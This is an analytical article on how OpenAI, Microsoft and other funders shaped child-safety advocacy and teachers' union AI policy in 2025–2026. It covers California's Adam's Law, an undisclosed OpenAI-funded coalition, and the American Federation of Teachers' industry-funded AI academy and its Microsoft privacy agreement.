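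The objection about lawsuits is the most serious. A limit on liability was worth a great deal to OpenAI, and the families who would have lost most from it had no part in the negotiations. In its announcement, Common Sense promised investigations and penalties by the state attorney general, but not a right for families to sue.

Still, this is weak evidence that OpenAI's partnership money had captured Common Sense. The partnership had not stopped Common Sense from backing AB 1064, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI had a rival measure and the money to campaign for it, which gave it more bargaining power than the partnership did. A group with no business ties to OpenAI might have settled too. Common Sense has not said how much the partnership was worth, which makes its influence harder to rule out.

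### The coalition and its emails

Lawyers working for OpenAI founded a campaign committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, according to Wilkins in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*. He was summarizing a San Francisco Standard investigation, published on April 1, 2026, which found that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder and that child-safety groups had endorsed the coalition's proposals without knowing this.

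Neither the coalition's website nor its emails to those groups mentioned OpenAI. Emails in February described the ballot measure as "sponsored by Common Sense," according to a summary of the Standard's findings by the software company Mysterium VPN. That was true, but it left out OpenAI, the sponsor that was paying. In March the coalition wrote again, asking groups to endorse a list of policy priorities.

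Its public launch that month was also confusing. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarized an NBC Bay Area story that reported OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition. A viewer would have thought that parents and teachers had started the group and that OpenAI had joined later.

At least two organizations withdrew after learning of OpenAI's role. One nonprofit leader told the Standard it was "a very grimy feeling" and described the emails as "pretty misleading," but stopped short of calling them lies. Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had declined to join after discovering OpenAI's involvement. He wanted parents, advocates and public health professionals to decide how to regulate AI, without the industry. A week after the Standard's story, in Fairplay's *Statement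 on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), he called the company's child-safety proposals "half-measures." OpenAI did not respond when Gizmodo asked about the coalition.

OpenAI's sponsorship was on the public record. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which the company filed with the state in January, includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI" in the committee's name, and anyone who searched the state's campaign records could have found it. But the director of a small charity who gets a friendly email about child safety has little reason to search them, and whoever wrote the emails could have included the same words.

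The groups probably did not endorse anything harmful. The Standard described the priorities as vague and fairly uncontroversial, although Wilkins thought they closely resembled the measure that critics had accused of shielding AI companies. Whatever the priorities were, the list of endorsers was valuable to OpenAI because lawmakers who saw it would have assumed that the groups had come together on their own, when OpenAI had recruited them.

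The parties to Common Sense's deal were publicly known, so critics could read the announcement, work out what OpenAI stood to gain and start organizing against the deal within weeks. The groups that the coalition recruited had no chance to work out OpenAI's interest before they lent the coalition their names. Golin and Steyer disagreed about whether to work with OpenAI, but each could make that choice knowingly.

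### Adam's Law

Common Sense and OpenAI stopped pursuing the ballot measure after the criticism, and the legislature took up the issue. Padilla introduced SB 1119, and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks introduced a parallel bill with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written AB 1064. By April the bills included a right for families to sue, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026).

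In California, outside groups often "sponsor" bills, as Common Sense had done with AB 1064, and legislative analyses name the sponsors. SB 1119 had no outside sponsor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) says the bill built on the framework in the ballot measure. CITED supported the bill. Encode, an AI policy group, also supported it but wanted it to be stronger.

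The legislature finished work on the bill on August 31, 2026. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Newsom signed it on September 10. It is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

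| | Joint ballot measure, January 2026 | Adam's Law, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Companies must use technology to tell children from adults | Companies must determine users' ages under state rules or protect every user as a child |
| Harms covered | "Severe harms" | Physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy, discrimination |
| Families' right to sue | Limited, according to critics | Yes, for actual harm from certain violations |
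| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and other public prosecutors, with penalties of up to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation |
| Independent audits | Every year | Every two years, starting by 2029 |
| Later amendments | Two-thirds of the legislature | An ordinary bill |

The critics got much of what they wanted on lawsuits. A family can sue if a child suffers actual harm because, for example, a company had no proper crisis plan or failed to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm. The law also preserves people's rights under other laws.

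The right to sue is narrower than it was in June, when the bill still allowed punitive damages. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. The law also moved some older duties toward minors into the new chapter, where families can recover only their actual losses, without the $1,000 minimum.

The final law made other concessions to companies. The June version would have required them to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. The signed version requires long-term memory to be off by default, but lets companies store conversations for users aged 16 and 17 to revisit. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), the company's vice president for global policy praised lawmakers for preserving "responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature." This praise does not prove that OpenAI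 brought about the change, and the company may have decided to support a bill that was going to pass anyway.

OpenAI had also used its deal with Common Sense in a letter to Newsom, citing its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act" as part of its record on child safety (OpenAI, 2026). Common Sense said in its announcement that it had written the act.

Steyer's compromise gave lawmakers a framework that OpenAI had already accepted, which probably helped, given what had happened to AB 1064. But the measure as written would have given families weaker rights, and they have stronger ones mainly because other groups refused to go along with it. Refusing was easier for those groups because they had not made the deal. In December 2026 it was too early to know how well the law would work, since most of its requirements start on July 1, 2027.

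### Grants from the OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the company and shares all but one of its board members with it. That stake made the foundation worth about $130 billion on paper in January 2026, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). In December 2025, the foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 nonprofits, an average of roughly $200,000 each.

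One grant recipient, PICO California, a network of religious and community groups, was due to receive $450,000. PICO also belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations that formed when OpenAI considered ending its nonprofit's control of the company. PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said that the grant did not restrict PICO's advocacy beyond the legal limits on all charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition.

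The grants were public and recipients could spend them as they liked, so PICO's members and other groups can judge its position for themselves. Its decision to stay in the coalition is a modestly good sign. McKellar said PICO would keep urging the foundation to give more, but asking a patron for more money is not the same as opposing it. Fighting OpenAI over a law would be stronger evidence of PICO's independence. A group that hopes for another grant can become cautious even if the first had no conditions, and corporate grants to charities that comment on federal rules raise the same concern.

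OpenAI has also pressured critics more directly. During a lawsuit with its co-founder Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits, including members of Eyes on OpenAI, for their internal messages about organizing and funding. It suspected that Musk or other competitors were behind the groups. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, Encode was among the targets. Another was a group whose chair lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC, a name the homeowners explained by saying their street used to be called Tesla Street.

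Ann O'Leary, then speaking as a lawyer for OpenAI, said the aim of the subpoenas was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations," The Decoder reported. It is fair to want to know who funds an advocacy group, even if a subpoena is a heavy-handed way to find out. O'Leary later signed the state form for the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which did not disclose its funders in its emails to child-safety groups.

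### Donors who want stricter rules

People who favor stricter AI regulation also pay others to work on AI issues. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places early-career reporters in newsrooms for several months and pays them. Its funders include the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI, and Coefficient Giving, which manages the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that Tarbell has supported reporting at Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times.

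In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported on OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, was helping to pay for the fellowship. NBC disclosed this only after OpenAI complained. OpenAI did not dispute the reporting, but it was right that readers needed to know about the funding, just as the child-safety groups needed to know who was paying for the coalition.

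Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and editors at the host newsrooms supervise the fellows. The fellows' work partly supports this, since they have written favorably about AI and criticized Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The criticism of Anthropic is the stronger evidence because Coefficient Giving has ties to Anthropic. But donors can influence the news without directing any story. If they pay for more reporters to cover AI, the public will read more about its risks than it otherwise would, even if every article is accurate.

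Politico reported in 2023 that one of the same donors, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), had effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which funded fellows who worked on AI in the offices of Democratic senators. The senators' constituents would have had as much trouble finding this out as NBC's readers did.

Critics accused OpenAI of trying to limit its own liability. These donors were not doing that, but they have strong views about what the law should be, and someone who disagrees with them could reasonably want to know about the money. Independent advice can also be hard to find when a few donors fund so much of a field. When Tani asked an expert on ethics in nonprofit media about Tarbell's arrangement, the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

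## The American Federation of Teachers and its AI academy

OpenAI is also one of three AI companies that pay for a teachers' union to train its members. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) announced the National Academy for AI Instruction on July 8, 2025, with $23 million in funding over five years and Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as partners. The academy offers free courses, starting with schoolteachers, and aims to reach 400,000 people, about a tenth of the country's teachers. The funding comes to less than $60 per person. The academy operates from the Manhattan headquarters of the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), the AFT's largest affiliate, which represents nearly 200,000 people in New York City.

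The announcement did not say how much each company would give. The Associated Press later reported that Microsoft would contribute $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $8 million in cash and $2 million in technical help, and Anthropic $500,000. Microsoft therefore pays for slightly more than half of the academy. OpenAI's help includes priority access to its technology, credits for building classroom tools on its models, and technical support. This saves the academy money and gets teachers used to OpenAI's products.

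That August, a compilation for union members, *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), noted that the parties had not published their contracts or a full account of the money. Without the contracts, members can't tell whether a company could stop paying if the union campaigned against it.

The union's executive council endorsed the academy only after the union's president, Randi Weingarten, had committed to it. On June 10, Weingarten, UFT president Michael Mulgrew and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman signed an agreement to launch it. The council, which consists of the national officers and more than forty vice presidents, endorsed it on July 22, six weeks after the signing and two weeks after the public announcement. The council could still have refused, but Weingarten would then have had to back out of a deal she had just announced with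 three large companies.

In its resolution *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*, the AFT's council promised educators "robust representation" on the academy's decision-making bodies. It did not say how many seats educators would hold or whether the companies could have any. Roy Bahat, who first proposed the academy, sits on the board. He belongs to the AFT and also runs Bloomberg Beta, a venture capital firm.

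### Why the union took the money

The AFT said in its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* that it was acting out of "strategic necessity, not blind trust." It argued that AI was already changing schools, that the federal government had made clear it did not want the union's advice, and that other people would decide how teachers and students used AI if the union stayed away. In the AFT's launch-day email to members, Weingarten also cited the Trump administration's hostility to public education.

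Construction unions make much the same argument about their work on data centers, which they say will be built with or without them. The teachers had a good case, since companies had been selling AI products for children to school districts for several years. But this was a better reason for the union to talk to the companies than to take their money. The academy's budget averages $4.6 million a year, or about $2.50 for each AFT member. Locals were due to pay the national union $20.43 a month per member from September 2025, according to the union's bylaws in AFT (2026). About 1 percent of that would have covered the training, though the union would have had to cut something else or raise dues.

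If the union had funded the academy from members' dues, it might not have gained the companies' attention. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said at the launch that the partnership would let teachers tell technology companies how to make AI that served children better. A company may listen more closely to a partner than to a critic, but it may also expect the partner to criticize it less.

### A harder line in 2026

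Weingarten's criticism became sharper. In a speech in Washington on May 27, 2026, less than a year after the launch, she called the spread of classroom technology "a huge experiment on kids." According to *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026), she wanted schools to stop using screens before third grade, except for children with a compelling need such as a disability. She also wanted no AI tools for elementary students, including digital tutors, and no companion chatbots for anyone under 16. Older students would use AI only under a teacher's supervision.

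Weingarten also proposed a tax on large technology companies to pay for the effects of AI on jobs, and asked the federal government to develop safety research and teacher training independently of AI developers. That last proposal is in tension with the academy, which trains teachers with AI developers' money. She said the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum. She was less happy with their response to the academy's proposed privacy and safety standards. The companies had been slow to accept the standards because they would have to change their products.

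Weingarten had a stake in defending the academy, so what she said about its curriculum is not strong evidence. Some of her members described the companies' role very differently that summer.

### Resolutions 49 and 50

More than 3,000 delegates met in Washington in July for the AFT's biennial convention. The executive council submitted Resolution 49, which turned most of the May plan into union policy and committed the AFT to promoting the academy as "a trusted, educator-led initiative." The Washington Teachers' Union, which represents teachers in the capital's public schools, submitted Resolution 50. The local union complained that the AFT had become too close to companies that were pushing AI into classrooms through "thinly veiled sales pitches." It argued that this was damaging the AFT's credibility and "making it harder to demand strict regulations."

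| | Resolution 49, from the executive council | Resolution 50, from the Washington Teachers' Union |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Promote the academy, and bar companies from schools if they cannot meet strict standards | Stop companies from selling AI to members without critical analysis |
| AI in schools | No AI tools for elementary students, and strict limits for older ones | Block the use of AI until strict regulations are in place |
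| Members who refuse to use AI | No specific promise | Support them if they face repercussions |
| Research | A consortium with no industry funding | No proposal |
| Data centers | Binding environmental limits and a tax | Support for locals fighting data centers in their school communities |

Both resolutions went to the committee on labor and the economy. According to AFT's *2026 Committee Reports, Volume One* (2026), the committee recommended Resolution 49 and marked Resolution 50 as "precluded" by that recommendation, so it made no recommendation for or against Resolution 50. It also marked as precluded Resolution 51, in which the Illinois Federation of Teachers asked the union to defend workers who refused unsafe or untested AI. AFT's *Resolutions adopted at Convention 2026* (2026) lists Resolution 49 but not the other two, and the delegates seem never to have voted on Resolution 50.

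Such a rule has an ordinary purpose. Members had submitted 104 resolutions for a four-day meeting, and the convention would have finished very few of them if it had debated every overlapping text. But these texts overlapped only in part. A delegate could support everything in Resolution 49 about screens and taxes and still think the union was too close to Microsoft. Delegates could try to amend Resolution 49 from the floor, where each speaker had three minutes, but the complaint about Microsoft was no longer on the agenda.

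The committee's chair, Shari Obrenski of the Cleveland Teachers Union, also sat on the executive council, which had written Resolution 49. Committees decide by majority vote, so she could not have settled the matter alone, but a critic of the council might have preferred a chair from outside it. The Washington local seems to have had wider doubts about how conventions worked, since it also proposed bylaws to give both sides of a debate an equal number of speakers where applicable and to guarantee committee members access to their own committee's sessions.

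### How the delegates elect officers

The same convention elected the union's leaders. Delegates sent by the locals vote for national officers, whereas members of the Teamsters and the auto workers' union now vote for theirs directly. Each local's votes are split equally among its delegates, so if a local has 1,000 votes and three delegates, each delegate casts 333.3333 votes. Delegates can mark a single box for a whole slate of candidates or choose candidates one by one, but they cannot mix the two methods.

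Delegates must sign their ballots, and the election committee does not count unsigned ones. A senior delegate from each affiliate hands out the ballots and collects them. Signed ballots can help members find out whether their delegates voted as promised, but they also let union leaders find out who voted against them, as open voting did at the Teamsters' 1986 convention.

Delegates re-elected Weingarten to a tenth two-year term, "overwhelmingly" according to AFT (2026). Sparks (2026), in *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*, notes that the AFT has no term limits for officers, unlike the larger National Education Association (NEA), and that only Albert Shanker, president from 1974 to 1997, has led the AFT for longer. Delegates had many reasons to support Weingarten that had nothing to do with AI, including nearly 60,000 new members in the previous year.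 The vote is therefore poor evidence of what they thought about the academy, and members who objected to the academy had no other vote in which to oppose it.

### What Microsoft agreed to

Weingarten told the convention that the union was still negotiating with the three companies over privacy. Microsoft was the first to agree, and Weingarten and Smith signed a memorandum of agreement on September 7, 2026. They announced it two days later. The full text, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), is 31 pages long and has blank spaces for other companies to sign.

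The agreement is between the academy and Microsoft. Weingarten signed for the academy as president of the AFT. The AFT is not a party, but it has some powers to enforce the terms. The terms cover information about students and educators, including what they type into an AI product and its replies.

| Microsoft may not | Exceptions |
|---|---|
| Train or improve AI models with this data, even after removing names | Improving a specific safety or security feature, such as one that detects a risk of self-harm |
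| Track behavior, log keystrokes, build long-term profiles or collect biometric data | The school district approves in writing, or the student is using one of two Microsoft tools for practicing public speaking |
| Sell or share the data | Sharing it to provide the service, obey the law or protect minors |
| Use the data for advertising | None |
| Offer features that simulate friendship or encourage emotional dependence | None |
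| Let AI act for students outside Microsoft's own systems, for example by sending messages | A district administrator turns the feature on |

Microsoft must also report data breaches to districts within 72 hours. Within a year, it must pay for a study of how well AI products work for different groups of students. The academy or a university chooses the researchers, and Microsoft cannot edit or delay what they publish. This is a sensible way to accept company funding for research, because the company gives up control before anyone knows the results.

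None of this protects a district until it opts in. A district can ask at any time to add the protections to its existing contract, and Microsoft must have a simple process for doing so. In a fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, Microsoft promises that districts can do this from November 1, 2026, without renegotiating. According to Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate*, Smith went further when he announced the deal, saying that the protections would take effect on that date in every district Microsoft works with, even if the district did nothing. Microsoft may intend to treat all districts alike, but under the text only a district that has added the terms to its contract can enforce them.

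A district that has done so can end its contract over a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, and can seek damages. The academy's powers are weaker. It must discuss an alleged breach with Microsoft, give it reasonable time to fix the problem, and take any disagreement to senior officials on both sides. If that fails, the academy or the AFT can remove Microsoft from the standard and announce the removal, usually after giving the company five business days to comment. Either body can go straight to court to stop serious continuing harm. The text sets no fines and gives families no right to enforce it themselves.

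The agreement lasts two years, and both sides must agree in writing to renew it. Microsoft can leave earlier with 60 days' notice. Its promises not to sell the data or train models on it continue after the agreement ends. A district keeps any terms it has already put into its own contract, but districts that wait may no longer be offered those terms.

### Checking the objections

One objection to the agreement, which its text supports, is that it leaves out many of the products schools use. It covers AI services "primarily designed and marketed" for students, educators and administrators, and excludes general-purpose software for office work, communication, search and similar uses, even when schools buy it. If a teacher used an AI assistant built for offices to write a report about a child, the agreement would probably not apply, though other contracts and privacy laws still would. The text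 does not list the covered products, and the form on which the academy should name those it uses was blank when the parties signed.

Another objection is that members never voted on the deal. The agreement does not provide for a ratification vote, and it took effect when signed. Unions do not normally ballot members on contracts with software companies, and this one does not set anyone's pay or working conditions. Seven weeks earlier, the convention had also told the union to develop strict standards for AI in schools. So delegates had approved the aim, but they could not judge the exceptions, which the parties had not finished negotiating.

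The union's publicity overstates the protections in places. The AFT's press release says that "students can never be tracked," but the agreement lets a district approve tracking in writing. Weingarten called the agreement "iron-clad," but it lets Microsoft use technical data about how people use its products to improve them, provided it removes anything that could identify a person and does not train generative models with the data. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) cites research showing that AI models can often identify people from anonymized data by combining small clues. If Microsoft could reasonably identify a student from such data, keeping it as technical data would break the agreement, but a school would have trouble finding out.

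Fairplay, which had declined to join OpenAI's coalition in California, responded to the agreement in its *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026). Its director, Josh Golin, praised the unions for winning limits on data collection and bans on using the data for AI training and advertising when lawmakers had done nothing. But he thought the agreement avoided the most important question, whether students should use these products in school at all. Fairplay wants schools to pause all generative AI for five years while researchers find out whether it is safe and useful.

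Golin also objected that schools would have to enforce the terms, a job he thought belonged to regulators. He worried most that the deal would persuade schools that the products were safe, or politicians that they no longer needed to pass a law. Weingarten said at the announcement that she would keep fighting for legislation, so the union was not offering the contract as a substitute, but companies that oppose a law could still argue that the contract makes one unnecessary.

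### Captured, or bargaining?

The events of 2026 count against the simplest charge, that three companies bought the union's support. After taking money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which still wanted schools to use their products, the AFT called for keeping those products away from elementary students and for taxing the industry. Similarly, on the day Mulgrew announced the agreement with Microsoft, he still supported a one-year ban on student use of AI in elementary, middle and most high schools in New York City, which has the country's largest school system.

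Resolution 50's claim that the partnership made it harder to demand strict regulation therefore looks weak, at least for rules about children, but it is harder to dismiss on other subjects. The companies must have welcomed the AFT's decision not to back a national pause on data center construction, but the union's deference to the AFL-CIO is enough to explain that decision.

The Microsoft agreement's value as evidence depends on how much the company gave up. Microsoft's fact sheet describes the commitments as principles it has "long championed," which suggests it gave up little. But Weingarten described months of intense negotiations. The exceptions give her account some support, since Microsoft is unlikely to have asked to exempt two public-speaking tools from rules it expected to have no effect. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic also signed a legally binding agreement with the two unions on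 safety, privacy and transparency, according to AFT (2026). By then, the union had won enforceable terms from two of its three funders.

If Microsoft broke the agreement, the academy would have to start proceedings against the company that supplies more than half its money. Its staff might hesitate to do that even if no one threatened them, so a year with no complaint would be weak evidence that Microsoft had kept its promises. The AFT can act in the academy's place, which helps because the union gets most of its money from dues. But Weingarten leads the union and signed the agreement for the academy, so the two are not very separate.

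The academy also gives the union a reason to want AI in schools. If districts adopted Fairplay's five-year pause, demand for courses on using AI in class would fall sharply, and the academy, which has a building, staff and a target of 400,000 trainees, would have to shrink or find another purpose. There is no evidence so far that this has changed the union's policy. The risk will probably grow as the academy's five years of funding run out and it needs new money. The union could reduce the risk now by publishing the funding contracts and planning to pay for the academy from dues.

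### Other unions' partnerships

The academy grew out of a December 2023 agreement between Microsoft and the AFL-CIO. They promised to share information about AI with workers and to bring workers' views into its development, and the AFT and Microsoft held joint symposiums for teachers in the next two summers. The agreement also included a framework under which Microsoft would stay neutral when the federation's unions tried to organize Microsoft employees. Neutrality makes it easier for workers to form unions that can bargain with Microsoft, so this part of the agreement could increase labor's independence from the company.

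The Associated Press reported that in 2025 Microsoft gave the NEA, the country's largest teachers' union, $325,000 to develop short online courses on AI and train at least 10,000 members in the first school year. The grant is less than 3 percent of what Microsoft promised the AFT's academy. The NEA gets less training for its members, but it could lose the grant without having to close anything.

Unions can also look for partners outside the large AI companies. On December 4, 2026, the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE), which represents stagehands and film crews, announced a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation to study and address AI's effects on entertainment workers (IATSE, 2026). The foundation is a nonprofit with less at stake in how studios use AI than Microsoft has in what schools buy. It still has a tie to the industry, because it owns the company that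 makes the Firefox browser, and that company has long earned most of its income from a search deal with Google.
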